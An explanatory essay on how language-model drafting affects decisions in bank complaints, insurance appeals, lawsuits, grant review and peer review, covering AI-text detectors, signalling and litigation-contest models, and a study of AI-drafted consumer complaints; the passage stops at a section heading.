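# AI-drafted advocacy in complaints, appeals, litigation, grant review and peer review

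## What is AI-drafted advocacy, and why would the writing affect a decision?

AI-drafted advocacy is any argument submitted to win a decision and written wholly or substantially by a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), even if a person edited it afterwards. It appears in complaints to banks, appeals against insurers, lawsuits, grant applications and replies to peer reviewers.

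Suppose a bank customer has paid two $35 overdraft fees because the bank posted her wages a day late. She writes a complaint in one long paragraph. She starts with the phone call in which an employee hung up on her, gets to the fees halfway down, asks for the $70 back and mentions the date of the deposit last. She pastes it into a chatbot and asks it to make the complaint clearer and more professional. The new version starts with the deposit, followed by the fees, the call and the request. Every date and amount in it was in the original.

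The second version gives the employee who opens it no more information than the first. If it is still more likely to get the complainant the $70, the writing has changed the decision. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) reports experiments on rewritten bank complaints and calls this a presentation effect, meaning that the way a case is written changes the outcome while its facts stay the same.

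### Contests that someone decides from text

In an adjudicated contest, people make competing claims and an adjudicator with authority over the matter chooses between them. The adjudicator may be a judge, a reviewer, a funder's panel or a clerk at a complaints desk. Unlike in a negotiation, the parties do not have to agree to the result.

Natural justice has long given parties the right to put their case, orally or in writing. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue that this right means little unless a judge is open to persuasion, but that a judge who always sides with the better advocate is also a bad judge. Persuadability here means how much a decision depends on which advocate wrote the arguments when the case stays the same. Suttle and Lillis expect it to matter most on hard questions, where competent experts disagree,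 because a competent judge should reach the same answer on an easy question whoever argued it. If they are right, good writing helps people with borderline cases most and makes little difference to those whose cases are hopeless or obvious.

It should also be worth more when the adjudicator decides on the papers, meaning from written submissions without a hearing or interview. Nobody can ask the bank customer what she meant, so the adjudicator has to get her account of the facts, and any impression of her honesty and care, from the text.

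At a company's complaints desk, the company rules on complaints against itself. In the US, customers can complain about a bank or credit bureau through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, which forwards the complaint to the company. The company has 15 days to respond and up to 60 to finish, and it chooses the label for the closed case, such as monetary relief, non-monetary relief or explanation only. The complaint handler has no single legal standard to apply and can weigh the company's fault against the cost of a refund and the trouble a refusal might cause. The customer can reply only after the decision, if at all. Because nobody outside the company rules on who was right, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) treats the labels as responses that firms reported, not as findings that a remedy was due.

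An insurance appeal begins after an insurer refuses coverage. The patient or doctor writes the appeal, a reviewer at the insurer decides it, and in the US many patients can then go to an independent reviewer outside the insurer. Reviewers judge the appeal against the wording of the policy and, very often, medical necessity, meaning whether accepted practice supports this treatment for this patient. The insurer has given its reasons in the refusal letter, so the appeal is a reply to them.

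In a civil court, each side files written arguments and can read and challenge the other's. A judge, or sometimes a jury, applies the law to the facts. In common-law countries, the claimant must usually show that their account is more likely true than not. Trials are oral, but judges decide many motions from the written filings alone. A self-represented litigant, called "pro se" in US courts, has no lawyer and may have to write filings against an opponent's lawyer.

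Grant applicants compete with each other for funding, rather than against a defendant. Researchers write proposals, outside experts score them on published criteria such as originality and feasibility, and the funder pays for the highest-ranked proposals until the money runs out. Some funders let applicants respond to the experts' comments before the panel meets.

Peer review is the check a journal or research conference makes before publishing a paper. A few specialists, usually unpaid, judge whether the work is sound, new and important enough, and an editor or senior reviewer decides whether to accept it. At many conferences, the authors may reply to the reviewers in a written rebuttal before the final decision.

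Suttle and Lillis call a setting trilateral when two opposing advocates try to persuade one judge, and bilateral when one party tries to persuade one reader. Courts are trilateral. Grant applications and rebuttals are closer to bilateral, since nobody has the job of pointing out what a well-written paragraph glosses over. Other things being equal, one would expect the writing to matter more there, though a reviewer who knows the subject can supply some of the missing opposition.

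### Presentation, substance and entry

The bank customer's chatbot changed only the presentation of her case. Priest, whose study also rewrites complaints while trying to hold the facts fixed, divides a complaint's features more finely, into delivery, structure and content. A presentation effect works only through delivery and structure. Delivery covers vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness, none of which should affect the remedy. Structure covers coherence and chronology, which matter only for how easily a handler can process the complaint. Content, which ought to matter, covers the evidence cited, the severity of the harm and the error alleged against the bank.

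Now suppose that an insurer has refused a drug as experimental. The patient asks a chatbot for help, and it points out a clause in the policy that covers any drug listed in a recognised treatment guideline, then finds the guideline. The appeal now contains a ground that the patient did not know about. If the reviewer reverses the refusal for that reason, the result is a substance effect, a change in outcome that comes from better arguments, evidence or legal grounds. A good adjudicator is supposed to respond to those. (The chatbot may also invent the guideline, in which case the substance has got worse.)

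The third channel is an entry effect, a change in who files and how many people do because filing takes less time or money. It can occur even if the writing is no better than what people wrote before. A tenant whose landlord has kept a $400 deposit may find that a lawyer costs more than the deposit and that drafting the claim herself would take a weekend. With a chatbot it takes twenty minutes, so she files. Without the chatbot, there would have been no case to decide.

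One session with a chatbot can trigger all of these at once, and a change in presentation can easily become a change in substance. A request to "make this stronger" can turn "I think they charged me twice" into "they charged me twice", which looks like a style edit but changes the evidence. A model may alter facts even when told to preserve them all, so Priest had two other language models compare a sample of the rewrites with their originals and list every difference in amounts, dates, order of events, responsibility, negation, certainty or the relief requested.

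### Why busy readers lean on polish

The usual starting point for explaining why a sensible reader might decide differently on the same facts is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in 1986. "Elaboration" means the effort a reader puts into thinking a message through. On the central route to persuasion, the reader weighs the arguments, for example by considering when the wages arrived and whether the account terms allow the fee. On the peripheral route, the reader relies on features that tend to accompany good arguments but aren't arguments themselves, such as fluent sentences, a professional tone or an air of expertise.

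Motivation and ability determine which route a reader mostly takes. A handler with forty complaints to close by the end of the day has little time for the central route, and little reason to take it when $70 is at stake. The shortcut is reasonable when a tidy letter takes effort to write, because tidiness is then some evidence of a sound case. People who can set out dates in order, for example, have often kept their records. But a chatbot can write a tidy letter for a weak case as easily as for a strong one, which makes tidiness less useful as evidence.

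Shin and colleagues explain the presentation effect this way, with clarity, coherence and professionalism as the peripheral cues. A rival explanation is that clear writing makes the central route easier to take. A handler who could not find the late deposit in the original paragraph finds it in the first line of the rewrite, and is persuaded by the argument itself. Clear writing should help a weak claim about as much as a strong one if it works as a cue, but should help strong claims and expose weak ones if it works by making the argument easier to follow.

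A complaints handler may also take lawyerly prose as a sign that a lawyer will get involved next, and may pay to avoid the trouble. The handler would then be making a judgement about the sender, largely regardless of the complaint's merits or how pleasant it is to read.

### How researchers infer AI use

Adjudicators rarely have a reliable record of whether a chatbot drafted a submission, so researchers mostly have to infer this from the text. They commonly use an AI detector, software that estimates from a text's features whether a language model wrote it. The detector produces a score, and the researcher chooses a threshold for classifying the text. Shin and colleagues label a complaint "Likely-AI" at a score of 99% or above and "Likely-Human" at 5% or below, then compare the two groups.

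Researchers can calibrate such thresholds on complaints written before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Hardly anyone wrote complaints with a language model before then, so practically every older complaint that a detector flags is a false alarm. Researchers can count the false alarms and raise the threshold until few remain. Shin and colleagues chose 99% partly because cutoffs of 80% or 70% produced more false alarms.

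Researchers can estimate how much AI writing a detector misses, which old text alone cannot show, by having a chatbot rewrite old complaints and counting how many the detector catches. The result applies only to the models and prompts they tried. Missed AI drafts and false flags both distort comparisons between flagged and unflagged complaints. For example, if 100 of 1,000 complaints are AI-drafted, and a detector catches 60 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 others, then 13% of the flagged group is human-written and the unflagged group contains 40 AI-drafted complaints. If AI-drafted complaints really won relief 10 percentage points more often, the measured gap would be about 8 points, assuming the errors are unrelated to who wins.

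Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, avoid labelling single documents. They treat a whole body of text as a mixture,

observed text = (1 − α) × human writing + α × AI writing,

and look for the share α that best fits the words observed. On consumer complaints from before ChatGPT, where the right answer was close to zero, the method gave 1.5%, which serves as its error floor. The price of the approach is that nobody can say which complaints make up α, or whether those particular complaints succeeded. A levelling-off in α is also hard to read. It may mean that people have stopped taking up the tools, or that newer models write in ways the method no longer picks out, and Liang and colleagues leave both explanations open.

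Light editing is the bigger gap in detection. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *MixDetect* that conventional detectors separate human text from text that a model generated in full, and much real use is neither. They describe the amount of editing as S = QM, where Q is the proportion of words affected and M is how heavily the model changed those words. Correcting the grammar throughout a complaint gives a high Q and a low M, while rewriting one paragraph from scratch gives a low Q and a high M, and a single score for the whole text cannot distinguish the two.

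AI editing also leaves different traces from AI generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human, generated and edited texts across five kinds of writing. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that its words were more evenly distributed. When a model edited a person's draft, variety rose only slightly and entropy fell. A detector that relies on the marks of generated text is therefore poorly suited to detecting edited text.

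Some newer tools, including *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), measure editing directly, but even these struggle to detect light editing. In tests reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), a version of EditLens caught about 8% of passages with the slightest polishing, 13% with minor polishing and 65% with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT, a conventional detector, caught under 2% at every level.

Other detectors err in the opposite direction. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that one of them flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of texts with major polishing, so its flag could mean a few changed words or a complete rewrite. This ambiguity is a problem for research, and a worse one for an office that punishes people based on a score. If a study uses a strict threshold, its "AI" group will consist mostly of heavily AI-drafted texts, and its comparison group will include many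 people who used a chatbot as a copy editor.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

Even if the labels were perfect, the difference in success rates between AI-drafted and human-written complaints would not isolate the effect of AI. People choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who do may differ from those who don't, or have different kinds of cases. These differences can themselves produce a difference in results, which is called selection.

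AI-drafted complaints can succeed much more often than others even if AI has no effect on the outcome. For example, a bank might grant relief on 60% of complaints about fees and 20% of complaints about credit reports, whether or not AI drafted them. If fee disputes make up 70% of the AI-drafted complaints and 30% of the others, the AI-drafted ones will succeed 48% of the time and the rest 32%. A researcher can correct for this by comparing fee disputes with fee disputes, because the category is on record. But a researcher can't do the same for how persistent people were or whether they kept their receipts, because those aren't on record.

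Selection can also hide a benefit. People who struggle to write in English have more reason than most to use a chatbot, and their complaints might have done badly without it. If the chatbot only raises their success rate to the average, a raw comparison of complaints written with and without one will show no difference.

AI drafting can also change the success rate by bringing in people who would not otherwise have filed. If 100 people file and 40 win, the success rate is 40%. If easier drafting brings in 50 more people with weaker cases and 10 of them win, the rate drops to 33%, even though 10 more people have won and outcomes for the original 100 have not changed. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their complaint records cannot fully capture this effect, because the records do not identify people who would not otherwise have complained.

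An experiment that shows readers two versions of one complaint eliminates selection, because the customer and the facts are the same in both. Holding these fixed also excludes substance and entry, so the experiment can measure only the effect of presentation.

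## How could cheap drafting change who wins and how much there is to read?

An experiment that compares two versions of one complaint measures how readers react to polish now, while only some letters are polished. Once nearly everyone has a chatbot, readers may stop giving credit for polish, and opponents may write longer replies. Economists modeled both reactions long before ChatGPT, and a few made-up numbers can illustrate how they work.

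### Polish as a signal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence proposed that a degree can raise someone's pay even if nothing on the course helps with the job. Able people find a degree easier to get, so most people who get one are able, and employers can infer ability from it. If everyone could get a degree with the same small effort, employers would learn nothing from it.

Careful writing may work the same way if it comes more easily to people with sound cases. Suppose that 30% of the claims reaching an adjudicator are strong, in the sense that a full investigation would uphold them. Before AI, 80% of strong claims and 20% of weak ones arrive polished. Out of 1,000 claims, 240 are strong and polished and 140 are weak and polished, so

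P(strong | polished) = 240 / (240 + 140) ≈ 0.63.

Only 60 of the 620 unpolished claims, or about 10%, are strong. An adjudicator who judged only by the writing, upholding the polished claims and rejecting the rest, would get 200 of the 1,000 wrong.

Now let AI raise the polished share to 95% of strong claims and 85% of weak ones. The sum becomes

P(strong | polished) = 285 / (285 + 595) ≈ 0.32,

which is barely above the 0.30 that the adjudicator could have assumed without opening the letter.

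An adjudicator should then give polish almost no weight and look for something that people with weak claims still find hard to produce, such as a bank statement. An adjudicator who discounts polish but checks nothing else, and upholds only claims that are probably strong, would reject all 1,000, because even a polished claim is now more likely to be weak than strong. All 300 errors would fall on people with strong cases, including 240 who would have won before.

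If the adjudicator doesn't adjust, the result depends on whether the number of winners is limited. A complaints desk that keeps upholding polished claims will uphold 880, of which 595 are weak. Strong claimants do better than before, and the bank pays for the mistakes. If a funder's fixed budget covers 380 awards and it picks at random among the polished proposals, it funds about 123 strong ones, down from 240. Picking at random among all 1,000 proposals would fund 114 strong ones.

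Even after the adjudicator has adjusted, no claimant gains by giving up the chatbot, because a polished claim now has a 0.32 probability of being strong, compared with 0.125 for an unpolished one.

Polish can still be a sign of a strong claim, though. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about his paper of that name, Bo Cowgill argues that AI makes skill harder to see under some conditions and easier under others. In the example, if AI raised the share of strong claims that are polished to 95% and left the share of weak ones at 20%, a polished claim would be strong with a probability of 0.67, slightly more than before. This could happen if a good draft needs raw material, such as dates and receipts, that people with weak claims don't have. It seems less likely if polish is only a matter of grammar and tone.

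Legal evidence can also work as a signal of this kind. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico (2001) gives the example of a regulation that costs a firm $100,000 to obey. The regulator will fine the firm $130,000 unless the firm presents certain evidence of compliance, which costs $20,000 to produce if it has complied and $140,000 if it hasn't. A firm that has broken the rule will pay the fine, because faking the evidence costs more. Complying therefore saves the firm $110,000 at the hearing, which is more than the $100,000 it costs. But if software cut the cost of faking the evidence to $20,000, the firm could ignore the regulation and present the evidence anyway. AI drafting is a fairly small problem for an adjudicator who relies on documents, but it would be a much bigger one if AI could also forge those documents cheaply.

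### Cover letters as a test of the signalling model

Hiring is a good place to test the model because there are records of both whom employers chose and how the work turned out. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers send in a price and a short written proposal. It compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, using about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications.

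They had a language model score the proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood its goal. Tailoring to the job counted double, and a proposal copied from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring. They also used click records to measure the time between a worker opening a post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better on this score raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. The score was useful to employers because workers who spent longer on an application scored higher, and hired workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted a five-star finish. Time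 spent on the application still did, but employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

This fits Spence's model well, with two complications. First, the letters did not all start to look alike, as they do in the worked example. Scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, so employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but they could no longer infer much from the difference. Second, the quality employers had valued was tailoring. Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that, even before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for the generic qualities in the study's score, which included clean English and a professional tone. The study is therefore better evidence about signs of effort than about polish in the narrow sense.

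It is also a comparison over time, and ChatGPT may have changed the jobs and the workers as well as the proposals. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed a shift of that size on the site.

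An individual applicant can still gain from AI even as letters in general lose their value. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site and found that workers with access to its AI tool wrote better-tailored letters and got more callbacks. The weaker writers' letters improved most. However, *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters without getting them more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more, much as the signalling model would predict.

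These results are hard to apply from hiring to adjudication. The effort an applicant puts into a letter is some evidence of how well they will work, but how well a customer writes has nothing to do with whether the bank posted their wages late. A complaints handler who can no longer judge customers by their writing might even make fairer decisions, provided that the handler checks the account instead. Grant review is closer to hiring, because a funder is also choosing a few people to do future work and a proposal can show how well they think.

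Employers can also rely on price and past ratings, and they find out whether they chose well. A complaints handler who believes a false story may never find out, so handlers have fewer chances to learn that polished writing is no longer a useful signal.

### A contest in which both sides write

The signalling model has no opponent in it. For a dispute between two parties, economists often start from a contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose that two parties fight over a prize of 100, and think of effort as pages of argument. Party 1 writes e₁ pages at a cost of c₁ each, and party 2 writes e₂ at c₂ each. Party 1's expected gain is

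100 × e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − c₁e₁,

and party 2's has the same form. Each side keeps writing until one more page adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs, which gives

100e₂/(e₁ + e₂)² = c₁ and 100e₁/(e₁ + e₂)² = c₂.

Dividing one equation by the other gives e₁/e₂ = c₂/c₁, so party 1 wins with probability p₁ = c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Adding the two equations gives a total effort of 100/(c₁ + c₂).

Suppose party 1 is a tenant who needs four times as much effort to write a page as the landlord's lawyer does. The "weaker side" here means the side that needs more effort per page, and its case may still be good.

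| Cost per page (weaker side, stronger side) | Weaker side wins | Total effort | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 1 (before AI) | 20% | 20 | 32 |
| 1 and 1 (AI helps the weaker side only) | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 and 0.25 (AI helps both sides) | 20% | 80 | 32 |

If AI cuts only the tenant's cost, the tenant's chance of winning rises from 20% to 50%, even though the lawyer responds by writing 25 pages instead of 16. If AI makes a page four times cheaper for both sides, each writes four times as much, spends the same amount as before, and has the same chance of winning. Whoever decides the case then has to read 80 pages instead of 20. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) similarly expect that advanced AI will not, by default, get consumers the legal outcomes they want at lower cost.

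The odds stay the same only if both sides benefit equally from extra pages. *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (Katz, 1988) shows that when costs fall for both sides, the side that runs out of useful arguments more slowly gains. Parties who litigate often may have this advantage, among others.

The biggest omission from the simple contest is merit. In Katz's model the court finds for the plaintiff if the plaintiff's arguments plus the merits of the case outweigh the defendant's arguments and a random element, and Tullock's formula is the special case in which the merits are even. Letting merit multiply the weight of party 1's pages by m changes the result to

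p₁ = mc₂/(mc₂ + c₁).

If the facts favour the tenant four to one (m = 4), the tenant wins 50% of the time at the old costs and 80% once the costs are equal. If the facts are four to one against the tenant (m = ¼), the figures are 6% and 20%. Cheaper drafting for the weaker side therefore helps its good cases by more percentage points than its bad ones, and with equal costs only the merits separate the parties. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for AI drafting. How much cheaper drafting matters depends on what Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, call the decisiveness of effort relative to true fault. If extra pages hardly sway the judge, making them cheaper will hardly affect who wins.

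Most lawsuits end in settlement, which the contest leaves out. Katz sets it aside too, but notes that what people will settle for depends on what they expect from a trial. At the old costs, the tenant expects to come out 4 ahead after paying for the drafting, and the landlord would pay up to 36 to avoid the fight. With equal costs, the tenant would refuse anything below 25 and the landlord would pay up to 75. AI could therefore change how much the tenant gets even if no judge reads what it drafts. If both sides' costs fall fourfold, the settlement range stays at 4 to 36.

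None of this is evidence about real courts. Katz's model implies that parties spend more on closer cases. He would like to test this, but notes that nobody has an objective measure of how close a case is.

### When rival advocates lead a judge to the truth

In Tullock's contest, more pages mean a better chance of winning. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* by treating arguments as information. They studied persuasion games, in which people with a stake in a decision choose what to show the person making it.

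Suppose a bank and a customer both know all the facts and can prove them. They may leave facts out but can't lie. The judge believes whatever the documents show and never wonders what is missing. The bank produces its terms, which allow an overdraft fee. If the judge would rule for the bank on the terms alone, the customer has every reason to produce the record of the late deposit. If another fact excused the delay, the bank would produce that. Whenever a missing fact would change the ruling, one side wants the judge to see it, so the judge ends up making the same decision as someone who knew everything.

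This works only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a fact would hurt both sides, neither will mention it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to make up for a judge being unsophisticated or poorly informed. Later work is also mixed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites models in which competition increases disclosure and others in which it reduces it.

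The judge must also be able to verify what the parties say. In Sanchirico's example, a single party knows that a number between one and ten is three, and wants the judge to think it is high. If the party can lie, it will say ten. If it can be vague but can't lie, it may say "between two and five" but not "between five and eight". A judge who announces that she will assume the lowest number in the range will then learn that it is three, because the party's best reply is a range that starts there.

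With AI drafting, a customer who didn't know which record mattered, or couldn't afford to look for it, can now produce it, which brings a real dispute closer to the one in the model. But a chatbot can also invent a precedent, which moves the dispute further from the model. The judge can look up the precedent, so the claim is verifiable in principle, but the model's result holds only if someone checks.

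*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) summarises a model by Froeb and Kobayashi that helps show when AI would do harm. The model treats evidence as flips of a weighted coin, with heads favouring the plaintiff and tails the defendant. Each flip costs the same, and each side shows the jury only the flips that help it. The jury mistakes these for a fair sample, yet still arrives at the coin's true weight.

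Tullock's formula explains why the side that is right wins more often, at least when the jury has no initial bias. That side can find evidence more cheaply. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time and each flip costs $1. The plaintiff pays an average of $1.25 for each head, and the defendant pays $5 for each tail. With these unit costs, heads make up 5/(1.25 + 5), or 80%, of the evidence the jury sees.

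If AI reduces the effort of honest searching by the same proportion for both sides, the jury still gets to 80% but has more flips to look at. If it lets both sides fabricate convincing flips with equally little effort, the share drifts to 50%, whatever the coin's true weight. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether being right still makes a case easier to argue.

The jury in Froeb and Kobayashi's model can also overcome an initial bias, but Botelho notes that this depends on the kind of bias. Farmer and Pecorino changed the model so that the bias multiplies the evidence instead of adding to it, and found that competition no longer removes the bias and can make it worse.

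Experiments offer some support for the hopeful view. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins had competing experts advise jurors. Competition led the experts to tell the truth often enough to improve the jurors' decisions, contrary to game-theoretic predictions. The decisions improved further when the experts faced penalties for lying or knew their statements might be verified.

All this applies best to courts, since grant applicants face no opposing advocate and a bank rules on complaints against itself.

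### The reader's time

These models also assume that somebody reads everything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, treats a reviewing office's load as the number of submissions times the reading each one takes. It warns that a cap on the number of submissions can fail, because applicants limited to one submission have a reason to pack more into it, and AI makes that easy. A funder that accepts 500 proposals for review has 5,000 pages to read if they average 10 pages and 9,000 if they average 18. This shift should be slower where a submission needs fieldwork or a clinical trial, and almost immediate for legal briefs and academic manuscripts.

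*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models what readers do when papers take little effort to write and attention is scarce. They can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. For a journal, this means rejecting it without review, sending it to referees or accepting it on the author's reputation. If submissions double while referees' hours stay the same, the journal has to ignore or trust more papers, or check each one less carefully. Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have ignored more applications. After ChatGPT's release, applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that the number employers considered rose only from about 12 to 17.

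Courts have less freedom to do this. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) documents a rise in lawsuits by self-represented litigants and points out that US federal courts can't refuse cases wholesale and that only Congress can add judges. A court with more to read must either take longer over its cases or give each one less attention.

Polish might matter more or less when readers are less attentive. In the elaboration likelihood model, a hurried reader relies on how fluent the prose is. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a model of peer review, assumes the opposite, that polish has more influence on a reviewer who makes an effort than on one who doesn't. Authors therefore have less reason to compete on polish when reviewers slack off. Both could be right, because readers cut corners in different ways. A complaints handler who skims still gets an impression from the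 prose, but a reviewer who hands the paper to a chatbot, or gives everything a middling score, may get none.

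## Do complaints written with AI win more relief?

Complaints written with AI seem to win more relief from US banks and credit bureaus, or at least they did while few people were using the tools. Shin and colleagues studied 1,134,512 complaints that customers sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between March 2015 and March 2024. They estimate that drafting with a language model raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. Their experiments also suggest that better writing can make readers more generous when the facts stay the same. The evidence that AI helps is fairly convincing, but the size of the effect at real firms is much less certain than the estimate suggests.

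### The gap in the complaint records

The data cover complaints whose senders agreed to publish them and wrote at least 500 characters, the minimum the AI detector needed. Before ChatGPT's release, almost no complaints reached the 99% threshold. By March 2024, 9.8% did. The true share of complaints written with AI was probably higher, because when Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit 100 older complaints, at least a quarter of the edited versions fell short of the threshold. Uptake was fastest in zip codes where many people speak a language other than English at home, although the difference had mostly disappeared by 2024.

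Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, firms granted relief on 49.3% of the Likely-AI ones and 39.9% of the Likely-Human ones. Relief could mean a payment or something else of value, such as easier loan terms.

About half of this 9.4-point gap disappears when complaints are compared with others on the same issue, from the same month and zip code. By a rough conversion of the results, the remaining gap is about 5 points for a complaint with an average chance of success. It could still come from selection.

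### Separating the chatbot from its users

A lottery for chatbot subscriptions would show whether using AI wins people more relief. Only luck would separate the winners from the losers, so the subscriptions would have to be the reason if the winners' complaints did better. Without a lottery, economists look for an instrumental variable, something that makes people more or less likely to use the chatbot but affects their results in no other way.

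Shin and colleagues used the share of households in the customer's zip code that have internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home. People with internet access can use a chatbot more easily, and people who find English difficult have more reason to use one. Both shares come from census surveys for 2017 to 2021, so ChatGPT cannot have influenced them.

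The method has two steps. The first predicts whether each complaint is AI-drafted from the two zip-code figures, along with the month, state, product, type of issue and local income, education and employment. The residual is the gap between this prediction and what the customer did. It reflects every unmeasured influence on whether the customer used a chatbot, such as confidence in their own writing.

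The second step estimates the chance of relief from both AI use and the residual, so that the residual accounts for the influence of those unmeasured traits. It also controls for the meaning of each complaint's text, represented as a list of 384 numbers. This step produced the 6.9-point increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

The residual had a small negative effect on relief. Among customers with similar recorded characteristics, those more inclined to use AI would have been less likely to win relief without it. Shin and colleagues call this negative selection. It runs counter to the worry that people who use chatbots are simply better at complaining, and it would explain why the 6.9-point estimate is higher than the 5 points left after ordinary controls.

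### Another route from zip code to relief

The design fails if the zip-code figures are linked to relief in some way that doesn't involve chatbots. For example, people with poor internet access might find it harder to send documents. Complaint handlers are unlikely to create a link by looking up a neighbourhood's internet statistics, and they have instructions to put the customer's account ahead of geography.

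To check for such links, Shin and colleagues examined 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was available. If the zip-code figures affected relief in some other way, they should have predicted it then too, but neither did to a statistically significant degree. In a February 2025 version of the paper, which did not control for the content of each complaint, internet access on its own did predict relief before ChatGPT. Shin and colleagues advised caution about using that measure.

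The check is also weaker than it sounds, because the zip-code figures make so little difference to AI use. Suppose that AI drafts 5% of complaints in the fifth of zip codes where the fewest people speak another language at home (about 4% of residents). In the fifth where the most do (about 60%), the study's estimates imply that the figure would be about 5.9%. If each AI-drafted complaint gains 7 points, relief rates in the two groups should differ by only

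0.009 × 7 ≈ 0.06 percentage points.

The data from before ChatGPT are compatible with a direct effect of home language more than ten times as large. An advantage unrelated to chatbots could therefore go undetected by the check and still account for the whole estimate.

A difference of 0.06 points is also too small to detect among the 244,407 complaints in the main analysis, so the narrow interval around 6.9 can't come mainly from differences between zip codes and must depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. The estimate also changes with the model. The 2025 version put the effect at 10.3 points, and an alternative linear model in its appendix gave 29.6. When Shin and colleagues compared complaints only with others to the same company, among the 200 companies that received the most, the effect fell by more than half, to roughly 4 or 5 points. That comparison matters because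 AI users may complain more often to firms that grant relief readily, but the published 6.9-point estimate does not include it.

Data from before ChatGPT also can't rule out another cause that arose later. For example, a credit bureau might have changed how it handled a kind of dispute that was common in certain neighbourhoods. Shin and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the relief rate rose by 5.7 percentage points more in zip codes that produced at least one Likely-AI complaint than elsewhere. They count this as support for their conclusion, but the difference looks too large to be due to chatbots alone. If AI drafted a tenth of the complaints in those places and raised each one's chance of relief by 7 points, the local rate would rise by only 0.7 points. Something else probably raised relief rates there too.

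Shin and colleagues drew a random sample of 300 complaints from the comparison group, which the detector had scored as entirely human, and found that 84 were exact copies of others, some possibly the work of legal representatives. If firms are less likely to grant relief in response to form letters, these copies would make AI-drafted complaints look more successful by comparison. But leaving out the copies did not change the direction or statistical significance of the findings.

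On a cautious reading, AI-drafted complaints did better than similar complaints to the same firm, perhaps by about 5 points, and the zip-code method adds little to the evidence. The evidence of negative selection comes from the same model and is no firmer than the model's other results.

### The same facts in better prose

Experiments avoid these problems because the researcher decides which complaints get edited. For the first two experiments, the researchers took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT rewrite each one three times, once to be clearer, once to be more coherent and once to be more professional. That made 80 versions, counting the originals. They chose these qualities because people in a pilot study most often said they would ask ChatGPT for them. In another pilot, readers rated the edited complaints about one point higher on a seven-point scale for clarity and coherence, and nearly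 two points higher for professionalism. Asking for any one of the qualities raised the ratings for all three.

In the main experiments, participants imagined handling complaints for a financial firm. Each read several complaints about different problems and rated how likely they would be to offer money, from 1 (not likely at all) to 7 (extremely likely). Shin and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

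| Participants | Complaints | Effect of editing on the rating (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 301 members of the public | 20 originals and 60 edited versions | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same 80 | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 406 people who had worked in finance | 50 originals and 50 versions edited for clarity, matched in length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

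In another pilot study, 216 people rated 108 complaints from before 2022, half of which had won money from the firm. The successful complaints scored 4.75 on average and the unsuccessful ones 4.20, a difference of 0.55 points. Editing in the first two experiments moved ratings by a third of a point, more than half of that difference.

In the third experiment, the edited complaints were no longer than the originals, and the effect was about half as large as in the earlier experiments. Length may explain part of the earlier effect, if readers assume a longer complaint is more thorough. But the third experiment also used different complaints, which were edited only for clarity, and the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

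These experiments are the study's best evidence for a presentation effect. The comparison of real complaints is weaker evidence because it controls for meaning using 384 numbers per complaint, which may not capture details such as whether a customer gave the date of a deposit. But the experiments can't show whether polish works as a cue or by making good arguments easier to find.

### From volunteers to real firms

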